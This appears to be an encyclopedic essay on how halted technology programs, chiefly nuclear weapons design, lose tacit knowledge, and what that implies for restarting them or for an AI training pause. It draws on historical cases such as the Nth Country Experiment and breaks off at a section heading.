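# Loss of tacit knowledge and expert teams when technology programs are halted

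## What a technology program knows and how a halt can lose it

A technology program is an organized effort to develop or produce something difficult, such as a rocket or a warhead. Governments and companies halt such programs fairly often, because the money runs out or the need passes, and sometimes want the product again years later. Some of the drawings usually survive in an archive, but the people who worked from them retire or take other jobs, suppliers turn to other customers, and much of what the workers knew was never written down. American weapons plants had this problem when they tried to make a warhead material called Fogbank again after a long gap, and a persistent story claims that NASA could not rebuild the Saturn V moon rocket because it lost the blueprints. The question of whether a halted program can be revived, and at what cost, now also applies to artificial intelligence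 (AI), where some people want to halt the training of more capable systems, possibly for years.

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

Explicit knowledge, such as a parts list or a computer program, has been written, drawn or coded, so a stranger can use it without meeting the people who produced it. Tacit knowledge lies in people's skill, judgment and working relations. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists whom Carrigan quotes in *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Before staff leave a halted program, someone can still record knowledge that just hasn't been written down, but a bigger archive won't preserve any knowledge that can't be.

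The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from skills such as cycling and swimming. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, and can do so even while holding a wrong theory of it. Recognition works in much the same way. You can pick out a friend at a glance, though any description of the friend's face would fit millions of other people. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over still pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognized him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

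Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without being able to describe them fully. Instruction always leaves a gap, he said, and the pupil closes it by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not say. Careful study of a skill can identify some of its movements, which helps in training, but the learner still has to learn how to combine them. A medical student may know every symptom in the textbook and still be of no use until he or she has practiced at the bedside.

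Polanyi treated all this as one phenomenon. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort, but haven't. For example, a grandmother's pancake recipe might leave out the half hour she lets the batter stand because she never thought of it as a step. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up only by living or working in one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives an example from his own study of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what local people count as good bread.

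Collins thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but that nobody can foresee doing so for the collective kind. In practice the three are usually mixed together, and they feel the same to a learner, who gets any of them by spending time with somebody who has it. Relational knowledge is the easiest to save before a program closes, since often someone only has to ask the right question, but once the staff have scattered it is lost as completely as the other two.

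The knowledge a program lacks can be a small detail. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet a significant number of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers found that technicians were assembling parts with bare hands. At 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, a trace of sweat is enough to wreck the rotor. Anyone who had built centrifuges could have told them to wear fabric gloves. They lost a number of machines and probably some weeks finding this out for themselves. That loss was real but fairly modest, so the example is also a caution against exaggerating the importance of tacit knowledge.

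The boundary between explicit and tacit knowledge also shifts over time. The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In the early days, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that laboratories can now buy. A program that restarts after a long halt may therefore be able to buy some of what it lost, provided others kept working on the same problem.

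### What a program consists of, and how each part decays

A program's documents seldom decay, but they were rarely complete to begin with, and they are scattered. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* points out that when the US Air Force buys a fighter plane, it gets the maintenance manuals but not the detailed papers on how to build the plane. Those stay with the contractor, which doesn't have to keep them after the contract ends unless the contract requires it. Plans also leave out skills that the reader is assumed to have. The plans for a house don't explain how to drive a nail, and if nobody alive knew how, the plans would be useless until someone learned again.

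A halted program loses skills as people leave, retire and die, and as those who remain get rusty. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, estimated that people who stop practicing lose half of what they gained from training in about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for measures that mix the two. These figures describe individuals who don't use the skill at all, so they can't be read as the half-life of a program. A welder who moves from rockets to ships, for example, still welds. The figures also don't show how quickly a refresher course restores what was lost.

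Losing the people themselves is harder to make up for. In the early years of the cyclotron, the first circular particle accelerator, the inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on it. According to Dennis, laboratories elsewhere still often could not build a cyclotron until they brought in one of the inventor's students.

Teams develop a shared understanding of who knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system (Kush, 2016). Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a 1995 experiment in which Liang and colleagues had group members learn an electronics assembly task either together or individually. The groups that trained together remembered more of the task, coordinated better and performed better. When such a team disperses, its members may keep their individual knowledge, but they no longer know whom to ask. This is one way that organizational forgetting, a decline over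 time in what an organization can do, happens without any individual forgetting anything.

Tools and plants take up space, which costs money. Rocket builders, for example, need jigs that can hold a fuel tank ten meters across. Once production ends, the owner scraps them, either at once or after storing them for a while. Somebody then has to design the tools again before anyone can build the product, which requires another set of drawings that may not exist. Suppliers that stop receiving orders close the line, or alter a material to suit their remaining customers and see no need to announce the change because the program no longer exists.

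A restarted program needs a trusted way to test whether its product works, such as a firing stand or a proving ground, and this need is easy to overlook. The Iranian engineers learned about the gloves because they saw their centrifuges break. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so a small error in remaking a warhead part might go unnoticed.

These losses happen at different times, so the length of a halt matters as much as the decision to halt. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings, where meanings are the shared beliefs that make the product seem worth having. A halt first breaks the links between these elements. For some time the elements remain, unused, and people can reconnect them, helped by knowing that they once worked together. Ritchie borrows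 the term "weak decline" for this state. In "strong decline", the elements themselves are gone because the materials have been destroyed and the people with the skills have died or can't be reached. Programs can recover from strong decline too, but with great difficulty.

### Three meanings of restart

People use "restart" to mean at least three different achievements. A program may make the same product again to the same specification. It may use newer methods to make a product that does the same job. Or it may resume progress and make better products than it had when it stopped.

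Old violins illustrate how having a product can differ from knowing how to make it. *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss* (Cattani, Dunbar and Shapira, 2012) examines the workshops of Cremona, Italy, where Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" made instruments in the early 18th century. The line of apprentices there ended without anyone ordering a halt. The masters taught by daily contact, wrote down little and guarded their methods as family secrets. Stradivari's sons continued only briefly before they died too, and del Gesù had no apprentices. The instruments became widely acclaimed almost a century after the best of them were made, once virtuosos were playing to large public audiences. By then, makers who wanted to copy them had the violins, some molds and drawings and a few scribbled notes, but no one to ask. Simone Sacconi, a restorer who repaired about 350 Stradivari instruments,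 came to believe that no secrets were left. Cattani and colleagues reply that he had learned the work routines without acquiring the tacit knowledge. The disagreement seems hard to settle, since no master is left to inspect the copies.

Modern makers do, however, seem to have built violins equivalent to the old Italian ones. In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), first-rate soloists playing under double-blind conditions tended to prefer the new violins and could not tell old from new better than chance. According to Inside Science, *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) compared three new violins with three Stradivaris in New York and Paris, and listeners found that the new ones carried better and liked them more. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* objects that listeners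 at a live test forget what they heard and that nobody matches the loudness, and it notes that blind tests with recorded passages have favored Stradivari. But this dispute is about which of two superb instruments sounds better, so the craft arguably recovered the function even though it failed to make the same product.

Engineers often prefer a new design to a copy of the old one. The Space Review argues that if NASA wanted to build another Saturn V, it would neither need nor want the original blueprints, because it now has lighter alloys, computer-controlled machines and welding methods that did not exist in the 1960s.

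Resuming progress takes different knowledge from reproducing past work. Stradivari and del Gesù spent their later careers experimenting with ways to strengthen the sound of their violins. A luthier who could copy one of those violins perfectly would not know from the copy what they meant to try next.

### Counting the cost

The restart cost ratio helps in comparing cases as different as these. It is the money, labor or time needed to regain a capability, divided by what it took to create it the first time. A ratio near zero means that the capability was only dormant, while a ratio near one means that the halt lost practically everything the program had learned. The ratio can exceed one if the industries that the first program relied on have disappeared. It is meaningful only for a specified restart. Money and time can give quite different ratios for the same case, because a rich sponsor can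 spend more to restart faster.

The Space Review reports that in 1992 Rocketdyne, which made the Saturn V's main engine, estimated that it could put an uprated version back into production for $315 million. That was about 18 percent of the original development cost of $1.77 billion, with both figures in 1991 dollars. The estimate apparently left out the special test stands, and NASA never placed the order, so nobody found out how accurate the estimate was.

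Irreversibility, on this view, is a matter of degree. Ritchie borrows a scale from David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo, who ranked forms of nuclear disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At one end, a state dismantles its bombs but keeps everything else, including the components. At the other, it also gives up the means of production. Ritchie grants that no point on the scale is final, since a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and expense, would probably succeed. Dennis reaches a similar view by looking at states that want a first bomb. A lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop them, but they will fail more often early on, spend more and take longer. Unlike the original builders, they know from the start that a bomb can work, and a halt does not erase that knowledge. For a sponsor with a limited budget or a deadline, though, a high enough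 ratio makes the loss irreversible in practice.

### What an AI pause would stop

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. What it can do depends on its weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Engineers set these numbers through a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months passing huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. The finished weights are files that their owner can store and copy. An AI pause is a deliberate halt to training more capable models. Some versions would also stop research, chip making or the use of existing models. After a pause, anyone who still had the files and suitable machines could run the same model again by loading the files, whereas a rocket builder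 has to manufacture each rocket. Whether progress could resume as easily is an open question, because it also requires researchers, working teams and chip plants.

Nobody has yet stopped frontier AI development for years and then restarted it, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. Historical cases can show that a loss happened and how, but not how common such losses are. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as breaking up a team, but only on a small scale and over a short time. Statistical studies of production records can estimate the rate of forgetting across many interruptions, but the estimate combines the effect of the halt with the effects of managers' choices about when to stop and whom to keep.

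## Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented: the theory and the weapons designers' testimony

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, that a long enough halt to nuclear weapons programs could destroy much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb, even if every document survived. After that, they argued, a country that wanted the bomb would more or less have to invent it again. This contradicts the common view that the bomb can't be uninvented because the knowledge of how to build one would remain even if governments dismantled every warhead.

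### How a halt could uninvent a technology

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the world won't lose its explicit knowledge of nuclear physics, short of a social catastrophe, because too many copies exist. Tacit knowledge is more fragile because it has to pass from person to person. If the weapons laboratories stopped designing and testing, and trained nobody new, the last skilled designers would eventually die without passing on what they knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest two generations as an example of a long enough halt.

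A government that changed its mind after that would still have drawings, reports and perhaps some old hardware. MacKenzie and Spinardi say it could not simply copy these, because no set of written instructions is complete. It would have to recreate the missing skill by trial and error, and they see no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time. It might also end up with a different skill. For instance, some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age way of chipping flint, but no one can fully check whether their method is the same.

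Nuclear weapons could be uninvented only if designing them takes much tacit knowledge. If textbooks and drawings were enough, the designers' deaths would hardly matter. Students have sketched roughly feasible bombs from public sources, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an official exercise of the same kind, but a sketch is not a working weapon. Most of the 1995 article is therefore about how much the builders of real weapons needed beyond book knowledge.

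The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, is the earliest case. Its founders expected a small job. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote that the theoretical problems needed three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. The first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years after the laboratory opened, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from engineering jobs that the physicists had thought would be simple.

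The physicists' book knowledge plainly wasn't enough, but what they lacked wasn't necessarily tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the physicists may only have needed the book knowledge of other people, such as metallurgists and engineers. They think the history suggests that the physicists did lack tacit knowledge, but they call this conclusion tentative because the historians who wrote that history weren't investigating the question.

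### What the designers said about judgment

Starting in 1989, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its younger rival, Livermore, in California. Neither interviewer had security clearance, and they asked only about unclassified matters, but they could still discuss how designers worked.

By then the laboratories had spent decades trying to make their knowledge explicit. Designers relied on computer programs, which they called codes, that were between 100,000 and a million lines long. But they said that the codes were approximations and that using them took judgment. Someone had to know which parts of a code to trust for a given problem, and how to interpret a test result that didn't match the prediction. One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up, saying the subject was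 "too dynamic".

Newcomers built up this judgment slowly. According to the interviewees, a physicist with a suitable background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Younger designers took their simulations to older ones for review, which could be brutal. One designer said that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears over the others. A test could also show more decisively than a colleague's opinion that a senior designer was wrong.

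Very few people had been through all this. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy, forty of them at Livermore. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers and that the number was falling fast. These are insiders' opinions about who counts as good, so the decline is more believable than any single figure.

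Designers' judgment mattered in the factories too. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and throwing away every damaged part would have cost too much, so the plants asked the laboratories which flaws mattered. In the late 1980s designers answered 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Production also relied on the plant workers' own skills. An insider whom MacKenzie and Spinardi quote wrote that documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and that individual workers learned to make up for what it left out.

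The interviewees' most useful recollections about halts concerned the three years from 1958 when the United States voluntarily stopped testing. During that time, designers relied more on their codes and trusted them more, especially after some of the senior staff left. One interviewee said that people began "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated one effect of aging, which cast doubt on many of the weapons already in storage.

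A three-year halt is far too short for a generation of designers to die out. The designers seem instead to have lost their caution. But the halt may not have caused their mistake. They could have held the wrong belief before 1958, in which case the halt only postponed the test that corrected it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees also said that they now understood that particular problem well, but that the weapons of the time were more forgiving of error than modern ones.

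### How long later countries took

Designers have reasons to stress their own importance, so MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that built the bomb later. A country that had the nuclear material and a good description of a working bomb should have found the rest fairly easy if explicit knowledge were enough. If it weren't, even a copy should have been hard work. They gathered these dates:

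| Program | Work began | First test or weapon | Years taken | Much contact with veterans of an earlier program | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | Apparently not |
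| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |

The Soviet bomb project comes closest to a rebuild from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Nobody from Los Alamos joined the Soviet project. Its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for 70 people to staff the design center, and he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his side "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". They may have repeated some of this work as a precaution, since people working from stolen documents have good reason to check them.

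More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they put together a working manual from memory, hoping in vain that it would spare them most of the original labor. A 1944 plan had provided for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952, the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. Even together, the mission's members had seen only parts of the work at Los Alamos, and knowing what the finished bomb should be like was not enough to make one. The bomb the British tested differed from the one they had set out to copy.

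The Soviet project took about 1.3 times as long as the original, and the British one about 1.7 times. These aren't true restart cost ratios, because a different country did the work each time, but they are well above zero. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that veterans matter most, since Britain had more than twenty and took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to money and priorities. Stalin gave the bomb everything it needed, while other British government organizations were reluctant to release skilled staff to the project.

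The bigger difficulty with the table is that each of these countries also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more people and money than designing the weapon. Nobody knows how long the design work would have taken by itself, so MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a bomb".

Two cases avoid part of this problem, though both have weaknesses as evidence. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to American nuclear material and Los Alamos's documents, but with few experienced designers and poor relations with the older laboratory. Its first three tests were failures or disappointments, and it had no success until March 1955. However, Livermore was deliberately trying something new, so these were not failed attempts to copy an existing design. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design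 that had already worked in a test, and still needed several years to master part of it. That report rests on remarks by American officials about a secret program.

Iraq is the best test of whether a country can make up for missing skills with money and equipment. Its program began in the mid-1970s, was well funded, and bought a great deal of specialized equipment from Western companies. When inspectors dismantled the program after the 1991 Gulf War, they found that it had no finished design and that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had bombed the reactor that Iraq may have been counting on for plutonium, so a lack of skill wasn't the only obstacle.

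MacKenzie and Spinardi also report evidence against their argument. Apart from Livermore's, the first test of every later program seems to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is as local and hard to recreate as they argue. Most later programs also got from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans, who took seven years. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, while France took eight.

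### Why a second inventor has it easier

The main reason, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, is that a second inventor knows a bomb can be built. Before 1945 most governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped to persuade the French that a country other than a superpower could build a bomb, and China's test in 1964 did the same for poorer countries. The Americans had also revealed which general approaches worked, so later programs could put their effort into one. After a halt, people would still know that a bomb can be built and which general approaches work.

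Related skills would also survive. People who run nuclear power stations know how to handle and machine nuclear materials, and engineers in other civilian and military industries have other skills that a weapons program needs. A country that had given up its weapons decades earlier might still employ thousands of people with part of the knowledge. Iraq had few such people, so it is a poor guide to what a rich industrial state could do after a halt.

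MacKenzie and Spinardi also admit that every well-documented program aimed for a sophisticated arsenal. Someone who wanted only a crude device might need much less judgment, particularly if they could buy the nuclear material. Experts disagree about how hard this would be. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that it would be alarmingly easy, but later put his name to an analysis that placed much more emphasis on the skills required.

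After these concessions, MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim is much weaker than the word "uninvention" suggests, and much easier to believe. It is closer to "friction", a word they also use. They expect that after a long halt, even a country with detailed records would need considerable effort to rebuild an arsenal. In a world with good inspectors, other governments might notice before it finished. They don't think the loss of skill would be enough without strict control of nuclear materials and governments that no longer wanted the weapons.

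### After the last test

The article also raised the possibility of accidental uninvention, in which a country keeps its weapons but loses the people who understand them. By then, the United States was in a position where something like this could happen. It had carried out its last nuclear test on September 23, 1992, after Congress voted for a moratorium, and it had no new weapons in development.

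At first the laboratories did lose people quickly. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at Los Alamos in 1997 and spent six years there, reports in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) that the laboratory's workforce fell from about 15,600 to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers, while more than 400 left. One geophysicist remembered people saying that you might as well walk away from your house because nobody would ever buy it.

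Money stopped the collapse, and Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied Livermore since 1987, describes how the laboratories got it in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* The law still allowed up to fifteen more tests before a permanent ban. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to explain why they needed the tests, and also invited three physicists who favored a test ban. All ten attendees Gusterson interviewed said the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing if they got the same resources as before.

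The program that followed, stockpile stewardship, cost $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion a year by about 2015. It paid for some of the world's fastest computers to simulate explosions, a giant laser at Livermore, and a machine at Los Alamos that X-rays mock weapon parts as they implode. Scientists could still experiment with plutonium under the Nevada desert as long as they stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers told Gusterson that the weapons' reliability still depended on expert judgment, and that these experiments were a new way to build and test that judgment.

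Stewardship is therefore an unusual kind of halt, because the government stopped the tests and the new designs but kept the staff, the buildings and the budget, and gave everyone difficult work to do. If the director's offer in 1993 was a fair estimate, keeping a weapons community skilled costs about as much without testing as it did with testing. Sponsors who close a program to save money are unlikely to pay that much.

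The designers whom Gusterson met on a later visit to Livermore were very confident in the weapons. They pointed out that experiments and simulations were converging and that designers agreed with one another. Gusterson was less sure what this proved. In 1995 a senior designer, since retired, had compared novices who rely on a code to drunk drivers, who think their judgment is excellent when it isn't. In 2012 the Department of Energy complained that shots of the Livermore laser weren't producing the energy that the simulations predicted. The laser first got more energy out of its target than it put in in December 2022, a decade later than a former director had promised. A laser shot that contradicts the code is arguably good for young designers, who need something that can prove them wrong, but it doesn't show them how a whole weapon would behave.

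Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person at Livermore to dissent publicly when the laboratory insisted that it had to test. He later objected to stewardship too. Under stewardship, the laboratories refurbish each weapon with updated parts, so it increasingly differs from the design they tested, and they rely on their judgment that the changes are harmless. Kidder wanted them to replace old weapons with identical copies of tested designs, much as Russia does. His plan would rely less on designers' judgment but demand more of the factories, and if MacKenzie and Spinardi's informants are right about documentation, a perfectly identical copy isn't possible.

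### Whether the skill survived

McNamara thinks the prediction of decline has held up badly. Writing nearly fifteen years after the last test, she found the weapons programs "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories meant to certify without a test. Congress later stopped paying for that warhead, but the laboratories are now developing another, the W93, again with no plan to test it.

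Her explanation is that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought too narrowly about knowledge. Designers, machinists, drillers, electricians and many others used to work together on a nuclear test, sometimes for years, and no single person understood all of it. Newcomers learned by taking on a small part and then a bigger one. They also came to see themselves as people who prevented wars, and they still did after testing ended. She argues that a community with such a strong sense of purpose will find new ways to train its members.

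McNamara also heard many worries. A senior engineer asked her, "how do you save a dying culture?" A designer she calls Robert pointed out that his profession has no equivalent of the bar exam. He said everybody had understood that nuclear tests qualified the important people, and he asked who would certify their replacements. The laboratories collected old papers, interviewed people with rare expertise and set up formal courses, but a commission appointed by Congress criticized the Department of Energy in the late 1990s for having no comprehensive plan. McNamara doubts that anyone can store knowledge like a commodity.

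Her evidence shows that the institution survived and that its customers still trusted it. Whether the designers could still do what their predecessors did is harder to say, because only a nuclear test would settle it and the United States has not carried one out. Fourteen years of generously funded work also can't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction, which concerned a halt of two generations in which no one trained successors.

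The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues instead that people remake tacit knowledge in each exchange between them. MacKenzie and Spinardi tend to write as if the skill were a stock that shrinks with every retirement. If Sims is right, a young designer who argues with an old one about a simulation is helping to produce knowledge that fits their current work, rather than simply receiving some of the old skill, and can later do the same with somebody younger still. The skill would then last as long as people kept working together on real problems, though it could change a great deal. Designers who have spent thirty years on simulations and small experiments may well know things about aging weapons that nobody knew in 1992, but they may be worse at judging a design that has never been detonated.

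By 2026 the generation of designers who took part in nuclear tests has almost gone. A designer needed five years to become useful, and one who joined at 27 in 1987, five years before the last test, would now be 66. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) gave much of the spring issue of its magazine to the problem of passing on knowledge. In it, Jason Kritter, who runs the division that looks after the weapons records, writes about mentoring and "lessons that can't be found in manuals or databases".

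The laboratory's most advanced tool, however, searches written records. It is a chatbot called Terrier, built by the laboratory's staff, that covers more than two million weapons documents on a classified network. The project began with interviews in which experts explained how the important concepts fit together. The team estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalog eight decades of papers, so large language models now summarize the documents and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. Jennifer Roos, the technical lead, says that most of the people who created the information "are no longer here". Terrier could save a new designer weeks in the archive, but it can't recover what those people never wrote down, and a reader still needs some judgment to know whether an old report answers the question.

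Weapons scientists don't often get to practice on real materials. In September 2025 Los Alamos used its proton accelerator to film plutonium in motion, which it had not done at that facility since 2007. One of the lead scientists had been working toward the experiment since 2016. Another recent experiment, an implosion of mock weapon parts, took eight years and was the 84th of its kind at the X-ray machine. A young scientist can learn a lot from eight years of setbacks, but won't complete many such experiments in one career.

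### What testimony from interested people can prove

Almost everything outsiders know about designers' judgment comes from the designers themselves, whose jobs were at stake. During the 1980s the laboratories told Congress that only testing could show that aging weapons still worked. Gusterson notes that Livermore went from insisting on this to denying it within a decade, and that its staff came to agree on the new position as they had on the old one. Each position brought in money at the time, so outsiders have reason to be wary of both.

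The two positions share the claim that the country must keep paying experienced designers because only they can judge. Designers could be expected to say this whether or not it was true. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired members to discuss its future. One of them suggested that if the laboratories couldn't test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons, and the record of the meeting shows no dissent. The suggestion seems to go against the speaker's own interest, but it also works as a threat, since few politicians would want to be responsible for that outcome.

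MacKenzie and Spinardi knew about this problem and looked for witnesses with different interests. The minority of laboratory staff who favored a test ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. Neither did the computer specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that the codes were good enough, and some of them gave strong reasons why the codes were not. Kidder, who publicly opposed his own laboratory, also relied on experienced designers' judgment when he argued that testing could stop. The agreement among these people is stronger evidence because they wanted different things.

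Even so, the designers' testimony shows only that they sincerely believed their judgment was necessary. Experts in many fields overrate their own judgment, and designers who have spent ten years developing it will naturally think it essential. To check, one would want to have veterans and novices predict the same nuclear tests with the same code, then compare their errors. Stronger support for MacKenzie and Spinardi comes from evidence that doesn't rely on self-assessment, such as the size of the British effort to copy a bomb that British scientists had helped build. This evidence shows that written knowledge and a few veterans were not enough in the 1940s, but it tells us much less about how quickly a modern laboratory would recover after a halt.

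### Forgetting as a goal

The laboratories treat the loss of skill as a danger, but Ritchie, who studies how disarmament could last, sees it as something a disarming country might want. He points out that a weapons complex needs continual funding, recruitment, modernization of its buildings and political interest. If that effort slackens, the complex begins to deteriorate, and a government that wanted its disarmament to last could let this happen or speed it up. Ritchie uses the American complex after the Cold War to illustrate how the deterioration might begin, although he calls the analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

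He separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intent. The loss of tacit knowledge reduces only the capacity. Intent depends on what people think the weapons are for, and a public that saw them as obsolete would be less willing to pay for a long and uncertain effort to rebuild them. Capacity and intent also affect each other. McNamara's designers maintained their skills largely because they and their funders still believed that the weapons kept the peace. Without that belief, it would be difficult to recruit anyone to learn the trade, however good the archive was.

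Ritchie's approach also has a practical limit, because a country with nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines keeps many of the relevant people at work. The surest way to make disarmament last would therefore be to restrict those industries too. That conflicts with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and with the use of nuclear power to replace fossil fuels. Ritchie doesn't claim that disarmament requires such restrictions, but without them, people in civilian jobs would keep practicing much of the skill, and a government could draw on it again.

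## Experiments in rebuilding from the written record

MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from real weapons programs, which often lacked money, plutonium or political support as well as skill. An experiment can show what skill contributes more clearly by giving capable people the documents, keeping them away from the original team and observing how far they get. Livermore tried this with the atomic bomb in the 1960s.

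### A bomb on paper

The Nth Country Experiment began in May 1964. Livermore wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). The name referred to a worry of the time that an unknown number of countries would acquire nuclear weapons after the first few. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, handled the technical questions for the laboratory.

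The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had just finished doctorates in other branches of physics and worked on the problem half-time. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Robert Selden, a low-temperature physicist doing his Army service, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified, but had to put any request for help with calculations in writing. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the managers feared that a weapons designer who heard a question might give away the answer by raising an eyebrow.

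The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden submitted their final report in December 1966, after two and a half years and about three person-years of effort. Nobody built the device, and the "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical. Frank later told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton told his State Department colleagues that the physicists had achieved a workable design. However, two Livermore physicists who reviewed it thought the designers had no good reason to be confident about the yield. The reviewers' calculations, which used codes that the designers didn't have, disagreed with some of the designers' numbers.

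One of the experiment's rules required the participants to assume that somebody could make any material into any shape, which removed the machinists, suppliers and plant workers from the problem, along with everything they knew. A cost estimate in Frank's report included several hundred employees just to produce the plutonium. Nautilus therefore goes too far when it concludes from the experiment that scientific know-how wasn't what limited the spread of the bomb.

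The participants also had some help from experienced people. When they wanted an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's staff worked out what would have happened and wrote back. This was meant to stand in for the support staff a real country would have, but the people answering were senior staff at one of the world's two most experienced weapons laboratories. A beginner country would have had to run the experiments itself and would have got some of them wrong.

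In other ways the rules made the task harder. The physicists spent a lot of time wording their requests, and early on they put off some questions because they didn't want to look foolish. Frank thought they suffered from having no colleagues who could listen to their ideas and challenge them. The physicists themselves chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, and said they could have finished the easier one much sooner. The reviewers said a real government might care more about quick results.

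The participants said they couldn't make a valid technical comparison between their three person-years and the work of the thousands of people at wartime Los Alamos, so the ratio of the two is not a good estimate of the relative effort of restarting a program. Like the people in every later program, they knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of physics published since 1943. A program restarted after a halt would still have the published physics, but its recruits might not be as good. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The participants also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, although they admitted they had once felt much the same about the atomic bomb.

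### A laser that wouldn't lase

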